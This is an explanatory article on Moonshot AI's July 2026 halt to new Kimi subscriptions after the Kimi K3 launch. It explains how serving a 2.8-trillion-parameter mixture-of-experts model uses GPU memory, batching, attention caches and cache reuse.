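# Kimi K3 and Moonshot AI's shortage of GPUs in July 2026

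## What Kimi K3 is and what serving a model involves

On 19 July 2026 Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the chatbot Kimi, stopped selling new subscriptions. It had launched a new model, Kimi K3, three days earlier, and users' requests had nearly filled its computing clusters in the 48 hours before the halt, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). Moonshot was running out of GPUs, the chips companies use to train and run large AI models.

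### The company and its model

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot in March 2023 and released Kimi that October. The company has only about 300 employees but is well funded. Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that it raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion, that its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and that its annualized revenue was more than $200 million. It has more trouble getting chips. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," its president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum earlier in 2026.

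K3 is nonetheless very large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training that make up a model. Moonshot's earlier K2 models had 1 trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese competitor, has 1.6 trillion. K3's context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is about a million tokens. Tokens are the units of text a language model processes, often parts of words. A million of them would cover several long novels or a big software project.

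According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), people could use K3 through the Kimi website and phone app, a desktop program for office work called Kimi Work, or Kimi Code, a programming agent that runs in a terminal. Software developers could also connect their own products to it through an API, which Moonshot bills by the token instead of by a flat monthly fee. Moonshot published the post on 16 July, already Friday the 17th in Beijing, and Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) gives the later date.

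Moonshot conceded in the same post that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests on new models, also scored K3 below both. It gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations, compared with 60 for Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). The best rival whose weights anyone could download, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 51. K3 was also fairly cheap for its rank. An average task on the index cost $0.94 with K3 and $2.75 with Fable 5, so customers who wanted something close to the best model at about a third of the price had a good reason to try it. GLM-5.2 was cheaper still, at $0.32 per task.

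That ranking is now out of date. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, in October.

### Why a finished model still needs chips

Training produces a model's weights. An algorithm works through vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Training takes a great deal of computing, but only until it ends, which for K3 was before the launch.

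Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. The weights do not change, but every answer requires new calculations with them, so the work grows with the number of users and how much each one asks for. A company cannot do this work in advance or save idle GPU time from the night for later, so it needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day for as long as people use the model. A lab can use many of the same chips for training, so serving customers leaves fewer of them for developing the next model.

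A Chinese company cannot simply order more of the best chips when demand for its product surges, because US export controls, introduced in 2022, require a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies. Since November 2026 the controls have also covered much remote use of such chips. Chinese labs "talk about it all the time", Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American.

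### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a programmer using Kimi Code asks why a test keeps failing. The software sends K3 the question and several files of code, perhaps 30,000 tokens in all. The GPUs handle the request in two stages that place different demands on them.

In the first stage, prefill, the chips process the input. All 30,000 tokens are there from the start, so the chips can work on many in parallel. For every token, most models compute two sets of numbers in each layer, called a key and a value, which they need later to relate new text to old. The system keeps these numbers in GPU memory as the KV cache. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. Its speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can calculate, and a single long input can keep a GPU fully busy, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026).

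The model then produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode. Each token depends on the one before, so the chips cannot start on a token until they have finished the previous one. At every step they have to fetch weights and the conversation's KV cache from memory, but they do little arithmetic with that data. Memory speed therefore limits the speed of decode, and a GPU decoding for only one person would spend most of its time waiting for data.

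Decode can take a long time because K3 always writes out its reasoning before its answer, and at launch it used its highest effort setting by default. Each reasoning token takes as much work to generate as a token in the answer. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* lists an output speed of 62 tokens per second. At that speed, a reply of 6,000 tokens, including reasoning, takes more than a minute and a half.

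Providers make decode affordable by batching, or processing many users' requests together. Once the chips have fetched a set of weights, they can use those weights to compute the next token for a hundred users in little more time than for one. The usual method is continuous batching, in which the scheduler updates the batch after every step, replacing finished requests with waiting ones.

Users can share the weights in this way, but each conversation needs its own KV cache, which in an ordinary model grows with every token of input and output. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of how serving systems manage these caches, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, a fraction of K3's size. The cache for one request of about 32,000 tokens takes up about 10 gigabytes, and the caches for a hundred such requests approach a terabyte,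 far more than one GPU can hold. The memory left for caches therefore limits how large a batch can get, as *TaxBreak* (2026) also describes. As more people use a cluster, it slows down gradually, because the batches grow and the chips have more cached data to read at each step. When memory runs out, new requests have to wait.

Moonshot designed K3 to ease this problem. In 69 of its 93 layers, a method called Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory that the model continually updates. The other 24 layers keep a cache that grows with the conversation. In Kimi Linear, an experimental model from 2025, the method cut memory use by up to 75 percent and made output up to six times as fast with inputs of a million tokens. Long conversations on K3 still take more memory than short ones, but the difference is smaller than in a conventional model of the same size.

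When the programmer replies, or Kimi Code reruns the test and sends back the result, the new request contains the whole conversation so far with a little text added at the end. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, requires the software to send back K3's earlier reasoning too. If the system has kept the stored data, it can process only the new text, which engineers call a cache hit. Otherwise, it must run prefill on everything again. The new request has to match the earlier one from the first token without a gap, so a change near the top of a conversation makes everything stored after it useless.

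Cache hits matter a great deal for cost. They can lower the cost per token by up to about 90 percent, according to *Tutti* (2026), a paper on storing such caches on solid-state drives. Moonshot's API prices show the same ratio:

| What the customer pays for | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Input with a cache hit | $0.30 |
| Input without one | $3.00 |
| Output | $15.00 |

Moonshot AI reports a cache hit rate above 90 percent in programming work, where an agent repeatedly returns to the same files. To reuse these caches, the system has to store them between messages. GPU memory is the fastest place to keep them but also the scarcest, so many systems move idle caches to the server's ordinary memory or to solid-state drives and fetch them when the user returns. Moonshot's serving system, Mooncake, also runs prefill and decode on separate groups of machines so that one user's long input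 does not delay other users' answers.

### Experts and active parameters

K3 uses only some of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the model into separate parts called experts. Each layer built this way has 896 experts, and a small component called a router picks 16 of them for each token. Two further experts process every token, as do the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones.

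K3 uses 104 billion parameters to process each token, less than 4 percent of its total. These are called the active parameters. Some early accounts, written before Moonshot had published its own figure, give about 50 billion. That is 16/896 of 2.8 trillion, but this calculation leaves out most of the parameters that are used for every token.

The design reduces the calculation per token, which depends on the 104 billion active parameters, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed. Each token may need a different 16 experts, so the system has to keep every expert in memory, and serving even one user of K3 requires a large group of GPUs.

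It also makes small batches less efficient. In a model without experts, every token passes through the same weights, so even a small batch shares them fully. K3 sends each token to only 16 of its 896 experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of 56 requests gives each expert one token per step (56 times 16 is 896), so the chips fetch that expert's weights to serve a single person. Sharing weights becomes worthwhile only when hundreds of requests or more run together. Running a model like K3 therefore costs much less per person with many users than with a few, as long as the provider has enough GPUs to hold both the model and the users' conversations.

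### Open weights

American labs generally keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, and customers send requests to those servers. Moonshot promised to make K3 an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run it on their own hardware, under the terms of its licence. This is less than fully open source, as the Stanford computer scientist James Landay pointed out to Scientific American, because the developer may say little about the training data or how it built the model. But once the weights are public, a cloud company with spare GPUs can offer the model to its own customers, so the computing power to serve it no longer has to come only from the developer's chips.

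Moonshot launched K3 on its own services on 16 July and said that it would release the weights by the 27th. The next day, Artificial Analysis listed Moonshot's own API as the point of access and noted that the weights were not yet out. Moonshot released them on 27 July, along with a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

During those eleven days, K3 ran only on chips that Moonshot owned or rented. A company that found Z.ai's service for GLM-5.2 too slow could take the published weights to another host or run them on its own servers. Nobody could do either with K3 when Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on the 19th.

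## Earlier overloads, the launch and the halt to new subscriptions

Kimi had overloaded Moonshot's servers before K3. The earlier episodes show how far the company could have seen the July shortage coming.

### Overloads before K3

In March 2024, five months after Kimi's debut, Moonshot raised the chatbot's input limit from 200,000 to 2 million Chinese characters, and users rushed to try it. At 9.30am on Wednesday the 20th, the company noticed an abnormal rise in traffic. Half an hour later, developers using its platform began to get system errors. The outage lasted at least two days, according to Jiang's *Outage hits Chinese chatbot of tech unicorn Moonshot AI*. Moonshot apologised and explained that traffic had grown much faster than its system could support. The Kimi app and website also crashed for hours on the 21st, according to local media reports cited in South China Morning Post's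 *Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot*.

The website and app together had 12.6 million visits that month, about four times as many as in February. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's chatbot on course to catch Baidu's ERNIE Bot* (2024) gives these figures and ranks Kimi second among Chinese chatbots, behind Baidu's.

By early 2026, business customers were competing for Moonshot's capacity too. The company ran short of API quota, which it allots in tokens per minute, soon after releasing K2.5. Some customers made spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), which relays a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian based on unnamed sources.

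The same sources put Moonshot's annual recurring revenue above $100 million in early March. This is the amount current customers pay, projected over a year. TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase* (2026) cites Wang Xinyu, a partner at the investment firm Meituan Longzhu, as saying that it passed $200 million in April. The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* reports that it reached $300 million in June, roughly triple the level of about three months earlier.

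Revenue is only a rough guide to the load on Moonshot's GPUs. Free users add to the load without paying, and subscribers pay the same fee in a busy month as in a quiet one. Some companies that relied on Kimi also didn't need Moonshot's servers, because Moonshot had published the weights of the K2 models and anyone could run them on other hardware. Gordon mentions, for example, that the American company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent Composer 2.

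Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026. Service faltered again, and the company reset users' monthly quotas.

One Kimi Code user complained in the Moonshot forum thread *Frequent "The engine is currently overloaded" errors even during low-traffic hours* that 30 to 40 percent of requests were failing with this message. Because the errors also came at quiet times, the user suspected a fault in how Moonshot's system routed requests. This is one person's guess, but an overload message can have causes other than a lack of GPUs.

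### From launch to halt, 16 to 21 July

Moonshot AI launched K3 on Thursday 16 July on all its services at once. App memberships ranged from a free tier to $199 a month, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Even simple questions ran at the highest reasoning effort, because Moonshot planned to add lighter settings only in later updates.

K3 cost $15 per million output tokens through the API, compared with $50 for the American model Fable 5. Other Chinese models were much cheaper, with Gordon giving prices of $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Customers who cared mainly about price could have chosen one of those, so the rush to K3 probably had more to do with its quality.

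The first rankings came within a day. On Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, K3 took first place in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that it scored 1,679 points and beat Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that K3 might be the biggest release of the year. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's broader index.

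According to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close to the best American ones for another six months. On Friday, July 17, shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7 percent, those in the OpenAI investor SoftBank fell 9 percent and those in Z.ai fell almost 30 percent, though a selloff in chip stocks had already begun before the launch.

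Moonshot's annual recurring revenue also rose more on Friday than on any previous day. Its president, Yutong Zhang, announced this on Saturday and said the company would release the weights soon, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. On Sunday Alibaba, one of Moonshot's backers, announced a rival model, Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters.

Late that evening, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions. Yicai (第一财经), a Chinese business news service, published the announcement at 22.58 Beijing time in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (2026). Moonshot wrote that requests had surged over "the past 48 hours", a period that began on the evening of Friday the 17th, when K3 was already available. TechNode took this to mean the first 48 hours after the launch, which makes the surge look slightly faster than it was.

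Those two days fell mostly on a weekend. Kimi Code and Kimi Work are tools for work, so Moonshot could expect even more requests on Monday, the start of the first full working week with K3.

On Monday the 20th, news outlets around the world reported the halt. Moonshot answered questions about who could still buy what, but had no date for reopening new subscriptions. Early on Tuesday the 21st, Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) described K3's rapid adoption and aggressive pricing as a cause of the selloff in Chinese AI stocks.

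### What Moonshot announced

Moonshot wrote a formal letter to its Chinese users and posted a similar message in English on X. Yang Liang of the Chinese news site DoNews reprinted the whole letter in 杨 (2026), *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*.

In the letter, Moonshot wrote that requests had far exceeded its estimates and were approaching the limit of its existing clusters, so it was immediately suspending new consumer ("C-end") subscriptions. It promised to devote all its existing computing power to current subscribers and to expand capacity at full speed. It would gradually offer more places as new capacity arrived, until normal sales resumed. Future subscribers would get separate plans for Kimi and Kimi Code.

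Moonshot did not disclose its number of users, requests or GPUs, or how much demand it had expected, so outsiders cannot tell how large the surge was. It also did not explain where the additional computing power would come from.

Hajdari (2026), in *Chinese AI model Kimi K3 halts new signups amid skyrocketing demand*, was nearly right in telling people who already had an account that nothing would change for them. On Monday Moonshot AI told Jiemian that subscribers kept all their benefits, that the old plans remained in force and that automatic renewals continued. But people who had switched off automatic renewal could not yet renew, and subscribers could not yet upgrade to larger plans. The company said it would gradually restore renewals and later allow upgrades.

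Moonshot announced only that it would sell no new subscriptions, and the letter did not mention closing Kimi's free tier. Hajdari and some other journalists wrote that Moonshot had stopped new "signups", which could suggest that nobody could open an account.

The letter did not mention the API either, and Moonshot very probably kept selling access to it. On the night of the halt, the company still listed pay-as-you-go prices for K3 on its developer platform. The next day, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot was serving K3 through the API. The Next Web's *Kimi K3 is so popular Moonshot ran out of GPUs* (2026) also listed the API as one way to use the model until the weights came out.

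If so, Moonshot cannot have given all its computing power to subscribers, as it promised in Chinese. According to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), the company said in the English version that it was prioritizing existing subscribers, which is easier to reconcile with continued API sales.

A programmer who missed the chance to subscribe could therefore probably still use the API and pay by the token. At Moonshot's API prices, a request with 30,000 tokens of new input and a 6,000-token reply costs 18 cents, split evenly between input and output. A hundred follow-up requests of the same length would cost about $10 with cache hits, and more as the conversation grew. The API was affordable for occasional questions, but costs would add up quickly for someone who kept a coding agent running all day.

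Customers struggled to get enough tokens per minute after the release of K2.5, and the same may have happened with K3. A price list does not show how much capacity a new API customer could get.

### How close Moonshot came to running out

Moonshot wrote in English that demand had "pushed close to the limits of our current capacity". Many journalists put it more strongly. The Next Web wrote in its headline that Moonshot was running out of GPUs, and Hajdari wrote that the company had run out of computing power. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* (2026) described demand as having reached the maximum, and Caixin reported that it had "overwhelmed" capacity. Liu and Zhang also used "overwhelms" in their headline, but in their article they described requests as approaching the limit.

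None of these reports contains a measurement of how full the clusters were, and most quote or paraphrase Moonshot's milder wording below the headline. The headlines are therefore not independent evidence that the company ran out of GPUs.

Users may notice little difference between a nearly full cluster and a full one, because answers slow down well before the memory runs out. Demand also varies during the day, so a cluster that is 85 percent full on average may have no spare capacity in the busiest hour. Moonshot could therefore truthfully say it was close to the limit while some of its users were waiting.

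The Chinese letter contains a hint that this had happened. In it, Moonshot apologised to people who had looked forward to K3 and had not had the experience they hoped for. Moonshot may have meant users who got slow answers or errors, but it could also have meant people who could no longer subscribe.

Moonshot seems to have avoided a breakdown like the one in March 2024, when traffic kept rising until the system failed. In July 2026 the company stopped selling subscriptions while it was still serving existing customers.

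Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge, but that the key reason was more likely its failure to fully anticipate K3's popularity. He added that the model needs a great deal of computing power, which makes capacity hard and expensive to allocate. A company that underestimates demand can recover quickly if it can get more chips at short notice, but Moonshot could not get them within three days.

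After K2.5 and K2.6, Moonshot had good reason to expect a rush when it launched K3, but the size of the rush was harder to predict. K3 also has almost three times as many parameters as the K2 models, so the company could not assume that each new user would need the same amount of hardware as before.

Moonshot had a motive to make demand sound impressive, because it was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation that could exceed $30 billion. The Next Web described having a model too popular to sell as an unusual but persuasive pitch to investors. But Moonshot turned away new subscribers just after its best day ever for recurring revenue, when it could have boasted about demand and kept selling. This makes it more believable that the shortage was real.

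### Slow answers and TechRadar's failed test

Shen reported on 20 July that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. Jiemian observed the same day that developers were starting to talk more about running costs, GPUs and the service's stability than about benchmark scores.

Overloaded clusters could explain the slow answers, but so could K3's long reasoning, even with plenty of GPUs free. Telling the two causes apart would require sending the same prompts at busy and quiet hours and comparing the response times. Shen gives no such measurements.

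Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar, installed the Kimi app on his iPhone to compare it with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but he could not get an answer because too many people were already using it. In his opinion piece for the site, *I tried to test China’s newest ChatGPT rival but couldn’t get in* (2026), he concludes that even the best models are useful only if companies have enough servers and GPUs to let people use them.

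TechRadar published the piece on 27 July, eight days after the halt and on the day Moonshot released K3's weights. Barlow mentions a report about Nvidia and an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. eWeek's *Nvidia Weighs $250 Billion OpenAI Backstop for Ohio Data Center* (2026) dates the original Wall Street Journal story to 26 July, so Barlow must have finished writing on that day or the next, though he may have tried the app earlier.

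Barlow writes about Kimi without naming K3. The app probably offered K3 by the time he installed it, but he quotes TechRadar's praise for an older model's performance in coding and document analysis. The praise comes from *Kimi AI review* (Mukherjee, 2026), which appeared on 10 July, before K3 launched.

His experience shows that Kimi turned away at least one new user in July with a message about heavy demand. This fits the shortage that Moonshot had announced and suggests that the halt to new subscriptions had not freed enough capacity for everyone who wanted to use the app. But a single case doesn't show how many people had the same trouble or for how long.

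The message also does not prove that the GPUs were full. A failure in the system that receives and routes requests could produce a similar message, as the Kimi Code user on Moonshot's forum had suspected. Moonshot may also have limited the number of free users to keep GPUs available for subscribers. Barlow had just installed the app and presumably had no subscription, so a paying customer might have got through at the same moment.

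## How much hardware one copy of Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot has not disclosed how many GPUs it used to serve K3, but the number needed for one copy can be worked out from the weights it released. The GPUs need enough memory to hold the weights and users' conversations.

### Fitting the weights into memory

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits per weight plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. The scaling factor is needed because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, too few for weights that vary widely in size. It adds a quarter of a bit per weight. At 4.25 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.49 terabytes (TB).

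The actual download is 1,560.94 GB, according to a deployment guide from Spheron, a GPU rental company. It is larger because Moonshot left parts of the model uncompressed, including the attention layers and the shared experts. InferenceX, a benchmark site run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists these parts along with the model's dimensions. K3 has 92 layers with 896 experts each, and each expert consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 weights. That makes 2.72 trillion weights, or 1.446 TB at 4.25 bits each. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* (2026) gives the exact total as 2.78 trillion, which leaves about 57 billion weights outside these experts. At 16 bits each, those weights add 114 GB, and the sum matches the download size.

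Data centres usually install these GPUs in servers that hold eight each. The last column of the table shows how many of these servers the SGLang cookbook uses for one copy. The cookbook is the setup guide for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving language models.

| Eight GPUs of this type | Total memory | Servers for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 640 GB | 4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.13 TB | 2 |
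| Nvidia B200 | 1.44 TB | 2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.3 TB | 1 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.3 TB | 1 |

A server with eight B300s or MI355Xs can hold K3 with about 740 GB to spare, but eight H100s or H200s are not enough. The weights take up more than twice the memory of eight H100s and over 400 GB more than eight H200s have. Compressing the weights to about 3 bits each would fit them into eight H200s, but would leave no room for any conversations. Some writers have wrongly claimed that eight H100s or H200s are enough, and others that no eight-GPU server can hold K3.

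vLLM is another open-source serving program, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* likewise reports that the model barely fits in one B300 server and needs at least 16 GPUs of the B200 generation. vLLM's recipe page gives a minimum of eight GB300s (B300-class GPUs that Nvidia sells in large linked racks) or eight of AMD's MI350X or MI355X. The uncompressed parts and scaling factors matter most for the B200, because at a flat 4 bits per weight K3 would just fit in a server with eight B200s.

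A copy of K3 that only just fits in GPU memory is not much use, because it leaves little room for conversations. One Hugging Face user ran K3 on 16 H200s with SGLang and posted the results as *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*. The weights took up 103 of the 141 GB on each GPU. After SGLang reserved its working memory, there was room for 308,608 tokens of conversation in total, enough for about ten conversations of 30,000 tokens but not for one that filled K3's million-token window. This may be why Nvidia's Dynamo deployment guide uses 32 H200s for one copy.

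The same user first tried vLLM, which loaded 130 GB onto each GPU instead of the expected 98 GB and left almost no memory for conversations. Doubling the number of GPUs to 32 lowered this only to 127 GB, so vLLM was probably copying a large part of the model to every GPU instead of dividing it among them. Software problems like this can double the hardware a model needs in the first days after its release.

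Starting K3 on the 16 H200s took 13 minutes, 11 of them for loading the weights. An operator with idle GPUs can therefore add a copy in about 15 minutes, which is too slow to keep up with traffic that jumps within seconds.

### What the experts save

K3's mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic needed for each token. A model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so K3, with 104 billion active parameters, does about 208 billion. A model of the same size without experts would do 5.6 trillion, 27 times as many. Both models would need 1.56 TB of memory for their weights.

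The amount of data the GPUs have to fetch from memory lies somewhere in between and depends on the size of the batch. Suppose the router picks experts evenly and independently for each token. The chance that one token misses a particular expert is then 1 − 16/896, and the chance that all B tokens in a batch miss it is that number multiplied by itself B times. The expected number of experts in use in each layer is therefore:

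896 × (1 − (1 − 16/896)^B)

In each layer, one token uses 16 experts, 64 tokens use about 613, and 256 use about 887, nearly all of them. During decode, each request in the batch contributes one token per step, so B is also the number of requests. At every step, the GPUs fetch about 111 GB of weights that all tokens use, plus 1.6 GB times the number of experts in use per layer. The 1.6 GB is the combined size of one expert from each of the 92 layers. The next table combines these sizes with the formula.

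| Requests in the batch | Experts in use per layer | Weights fetched per step | Weights fetched per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 8 | 120 | 305 GB | 38 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 1,100 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 887 | 1,540 GB | 6 GB |
| 1,024 | 896 | 1,560 GB | 1.5 GB |

K3 is quick for its size when it serves a single user, because the GPUs fetch less than a tenth of the weights at each step. But that user occupies a whole copy of the model. Serving 64 requests at once instead of one makes the GPUs fetch eight times as much data, whereas in a model without experts the amount would not change. K3 gets the full benefit of batching only beyond about 256 requests, when nearly every expert is in use and more requests add almost nothing to the data fetched.

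Real routers choose some experts more often than others, and tokens from similar texts tend to need similar experts. A batch of programming questions may therefore use fewer experts than the formula predicts, with more tokens going to the popular ones. Moonshot used a method called Quantile Balancing in training to spread tokens more evenly. SemiAnalysis explains in *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (2026) that after each batch the method adjusts the router's scores by the amount that would have given every expert an equal share of the tokens.

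### Why Moonshot recommends 64 linked accelerators

Moonshot recommends running K3 on "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators", meaning large groups of GPUs with very fast connections between them. Its launch post gives efficiency as the reason, and the model can run on far fewer GPUs. Spheron's guide dismisses the recommendation as a minor point and starts from four H100 servers.

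A large group of GPUs saves memory by sharing one copy of the weights. Eight separate B300 servers have 18.4 TB in total, but each needs its own copy, which leaves 5.9 TB for conversations. If the same 64 GPUs share one copy, with each GPU holding 14 of the 896 experts in each layer, 16.9 TB is left. The real gain is smaller, because it is often faster to keep a full copy of the attention weights on every GPU. That copy takes up 72 GB per GPU, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), so the 63 extra copies would use up about 4.5 TB of the savings.

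Sharing one copy among more GPUs also makes better use of each expert. In the SGLang cookbook's standard setup, one B300 server can handle at most 101 requests at a time. Each expert then gets fewer than two tokens per step on average, so the GPUs fetch its weights to process very few tokens. If 64 GPUs share one copy and handle eight times as many requests, each expert gets about 14 tokens per step.

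Splitting the experts across GPUs creates traffic between them. In each layer, a token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its 16 experts, and the results have to come back. K3 sends each expert a compressed version of the data that is 3,584 numbers long. Across 92 layers, that adds up to about 5.3 million numbers per token in each direction. If each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, each token requires about 16 megabytes of traffic. A GPU that processes 3,000 tokens per second would have to exchange nearly 50 GB of data per second, which would fill a 400-gigabit network connection, a common speed between servers. The direct links inside a large rack are many times faster.

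SemiAnalysis derives a formula for the time GPUs spend on this traffic relative to the time they spend calculating:

(P × F) / (6 × m × W) × (1 − 1/E)

P is the number of bytes moved per number, F the calculating speed of a GPU, m the inner width of an expert (3,072 in K3), W the speed of the connection and E the number of GPUs. Going from 8 GPUs to 64 raises the ratio by only an eighth, because even with 8, most of a token's experts are on other GPUs. A connection ten times slower makes the ratio ten times larger, which is why Moonshot asks for linked accelerators and not just a large number of them.

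The same analysis suggests that Moonshot compresses the data sent to experts so that using more of them doesn't increase traffic. The K2 models used 8 experts per token and sent 7,168 numbers to each. K3 uses twice as many experts but sends half as much data to each, so the traffic per layer stays the same.

### The memory a conversation takes

Kimi Delta Attention, the method in 69 of K3's 93 layers, stores what it has read in tables of fixed size. Each layer has 96 attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers, as codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, also describes. Each new token updates the table instead of adding to a growing cache:

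u = β × (v − (D S)ᵀ k)
new S = D S + k uᵀ

S is the table, k and v are the new token's key and value, and D and β are numbers the model computes for each token. The model first uses D to fade the table's old contents, at a different rate for each row. It then looks up k in the faded table, compares the result with v, the value it should return, and stores a share β of the difference. This correction is the "delta" in the name. Without it, old and new information would pile up in the table and blur together.

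The tables hold 96 × 128 × 128 numbers in each of 69 layers, for a total of 108.5 million. At 4 bytes each, they take up 434 MB per conversation, regardless of its length. LMSYS gives 54 MB per GPU for a group of eight, which comes to the same total.

The other 24 layers use a method called Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA), which keeps an exact record of every token but compresses its keys and values into one short list. In the released configuration, the list has 512 numbers, plus 64 for a separate part of the key. At 2 bytes per number, the 24 layers store 27.6 kilobytes per token:

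24 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 27,648 bytes

A million-token conversation therefore takes up 27.6 GB, plus 0.4 GB for the fixed-size tables. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 22.9 GiB (24.6 GB), because it counts only the 512 numbers. LMSYS's figure of about 27 KB per token and the space for 308,608 tokens on the H200s both match the larger count. If all 93 layers used MLA, a million tokens would take up 107 GB.

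Even with this saving, a server can end up storing the same 28 GB several times. Engineers usually divide attention among GPUs by head, but an MLA layer has only one compressed list for all its heads, so each GPU has to keep the whole list. On a server with eight GPUs, a million-token conversation then takes up 27.6 GB on each GPU, or 221 GB in total. LMSYS avoids this by dividing the list by token position, so each of eight GPUs stores every eighth token. On eight GB300s, this raised the total capacity from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million. The GPUs have to exchange partial results once in each MLA layer, which takes some time.

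SemiAnalysis measured how quickly programming agents can fill a server by replaying recordings of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on K3. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and the median session had 65 turns. After loading the weights, a server with eight B300s had room for 3.25 million tokens, or about 23 conversations with the median input length. Throughput stopped rising beyond 8 simultaneous sessions. The server was deleting stored conversations before the agents came back to them, so the share of input it could reuse fell below 10 percent, compared with the 95 percent possible with unlimited memory. It had to reprocess almost all of each conversation at every turn.

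Moving idle conversations to the server's ordinary memory helps, and later setups on vLLM's recipe page do this with 1.8 TB or more per server. SemiAnalysis also questions Moonshot's choice of MLA, because MLA reduces work during decode but adds calculation during prefill. Agents that read 142,000 tokens and write 444 would benefit from a design that reduces work during prefill, even if it adds some during decode. The firm expects Moonshot to replace MLA in a future model.

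### Reusing stored input

Kimi Delta Attention makes cache hits harder to get. An ordinary cache has a separate entry for each token, so if a new request shares its first 20,000 tokens with an old one, the system can reuse those entries. K3's fixed-size tables mix all earlier tokens together, so the system can't work backwards from the final tables to their state after token 20,000. It can resume from that point only if it saved a copy of the tables there.

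Saving a copy after every token is impractical because, at 434 MB each, the copies for one 30,000-token prompt would take up 13 TB. For earlier models, serving programs had dealt with this by storing the tables in large blocks that each covered several thousand tokens, and a request could reuse stored input only up to the end of a full block. The vLLM team's *A Preview of Production-Scale Kimi K3 Support on vLLM* (2026) explains that two requests that shared almost their entire prompt might therefore reuse nothing.

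Moonshot and the vLLM developers solved this by separating how the program stores the tables from how it finds matching text. The program still allocates memory in large blocks, but it can now save a valid copy of the tables partway through a block and compare prompts in much smaller units, which are 128 tokens long in vLLM's current recipes. A new request that matches gets its own copy of the saved tables and continues from there, leaving the original intact for other requests.

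The program also has to choose which copies to keep. By default, vLLM saves one at the end of each prompt, because the next request usually begins with that prompt. Operators can add copies at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. For text that many users share, such as a long set of instructions, vLLM saves a copy where the shared text ends, but only after that text has appeared twice.

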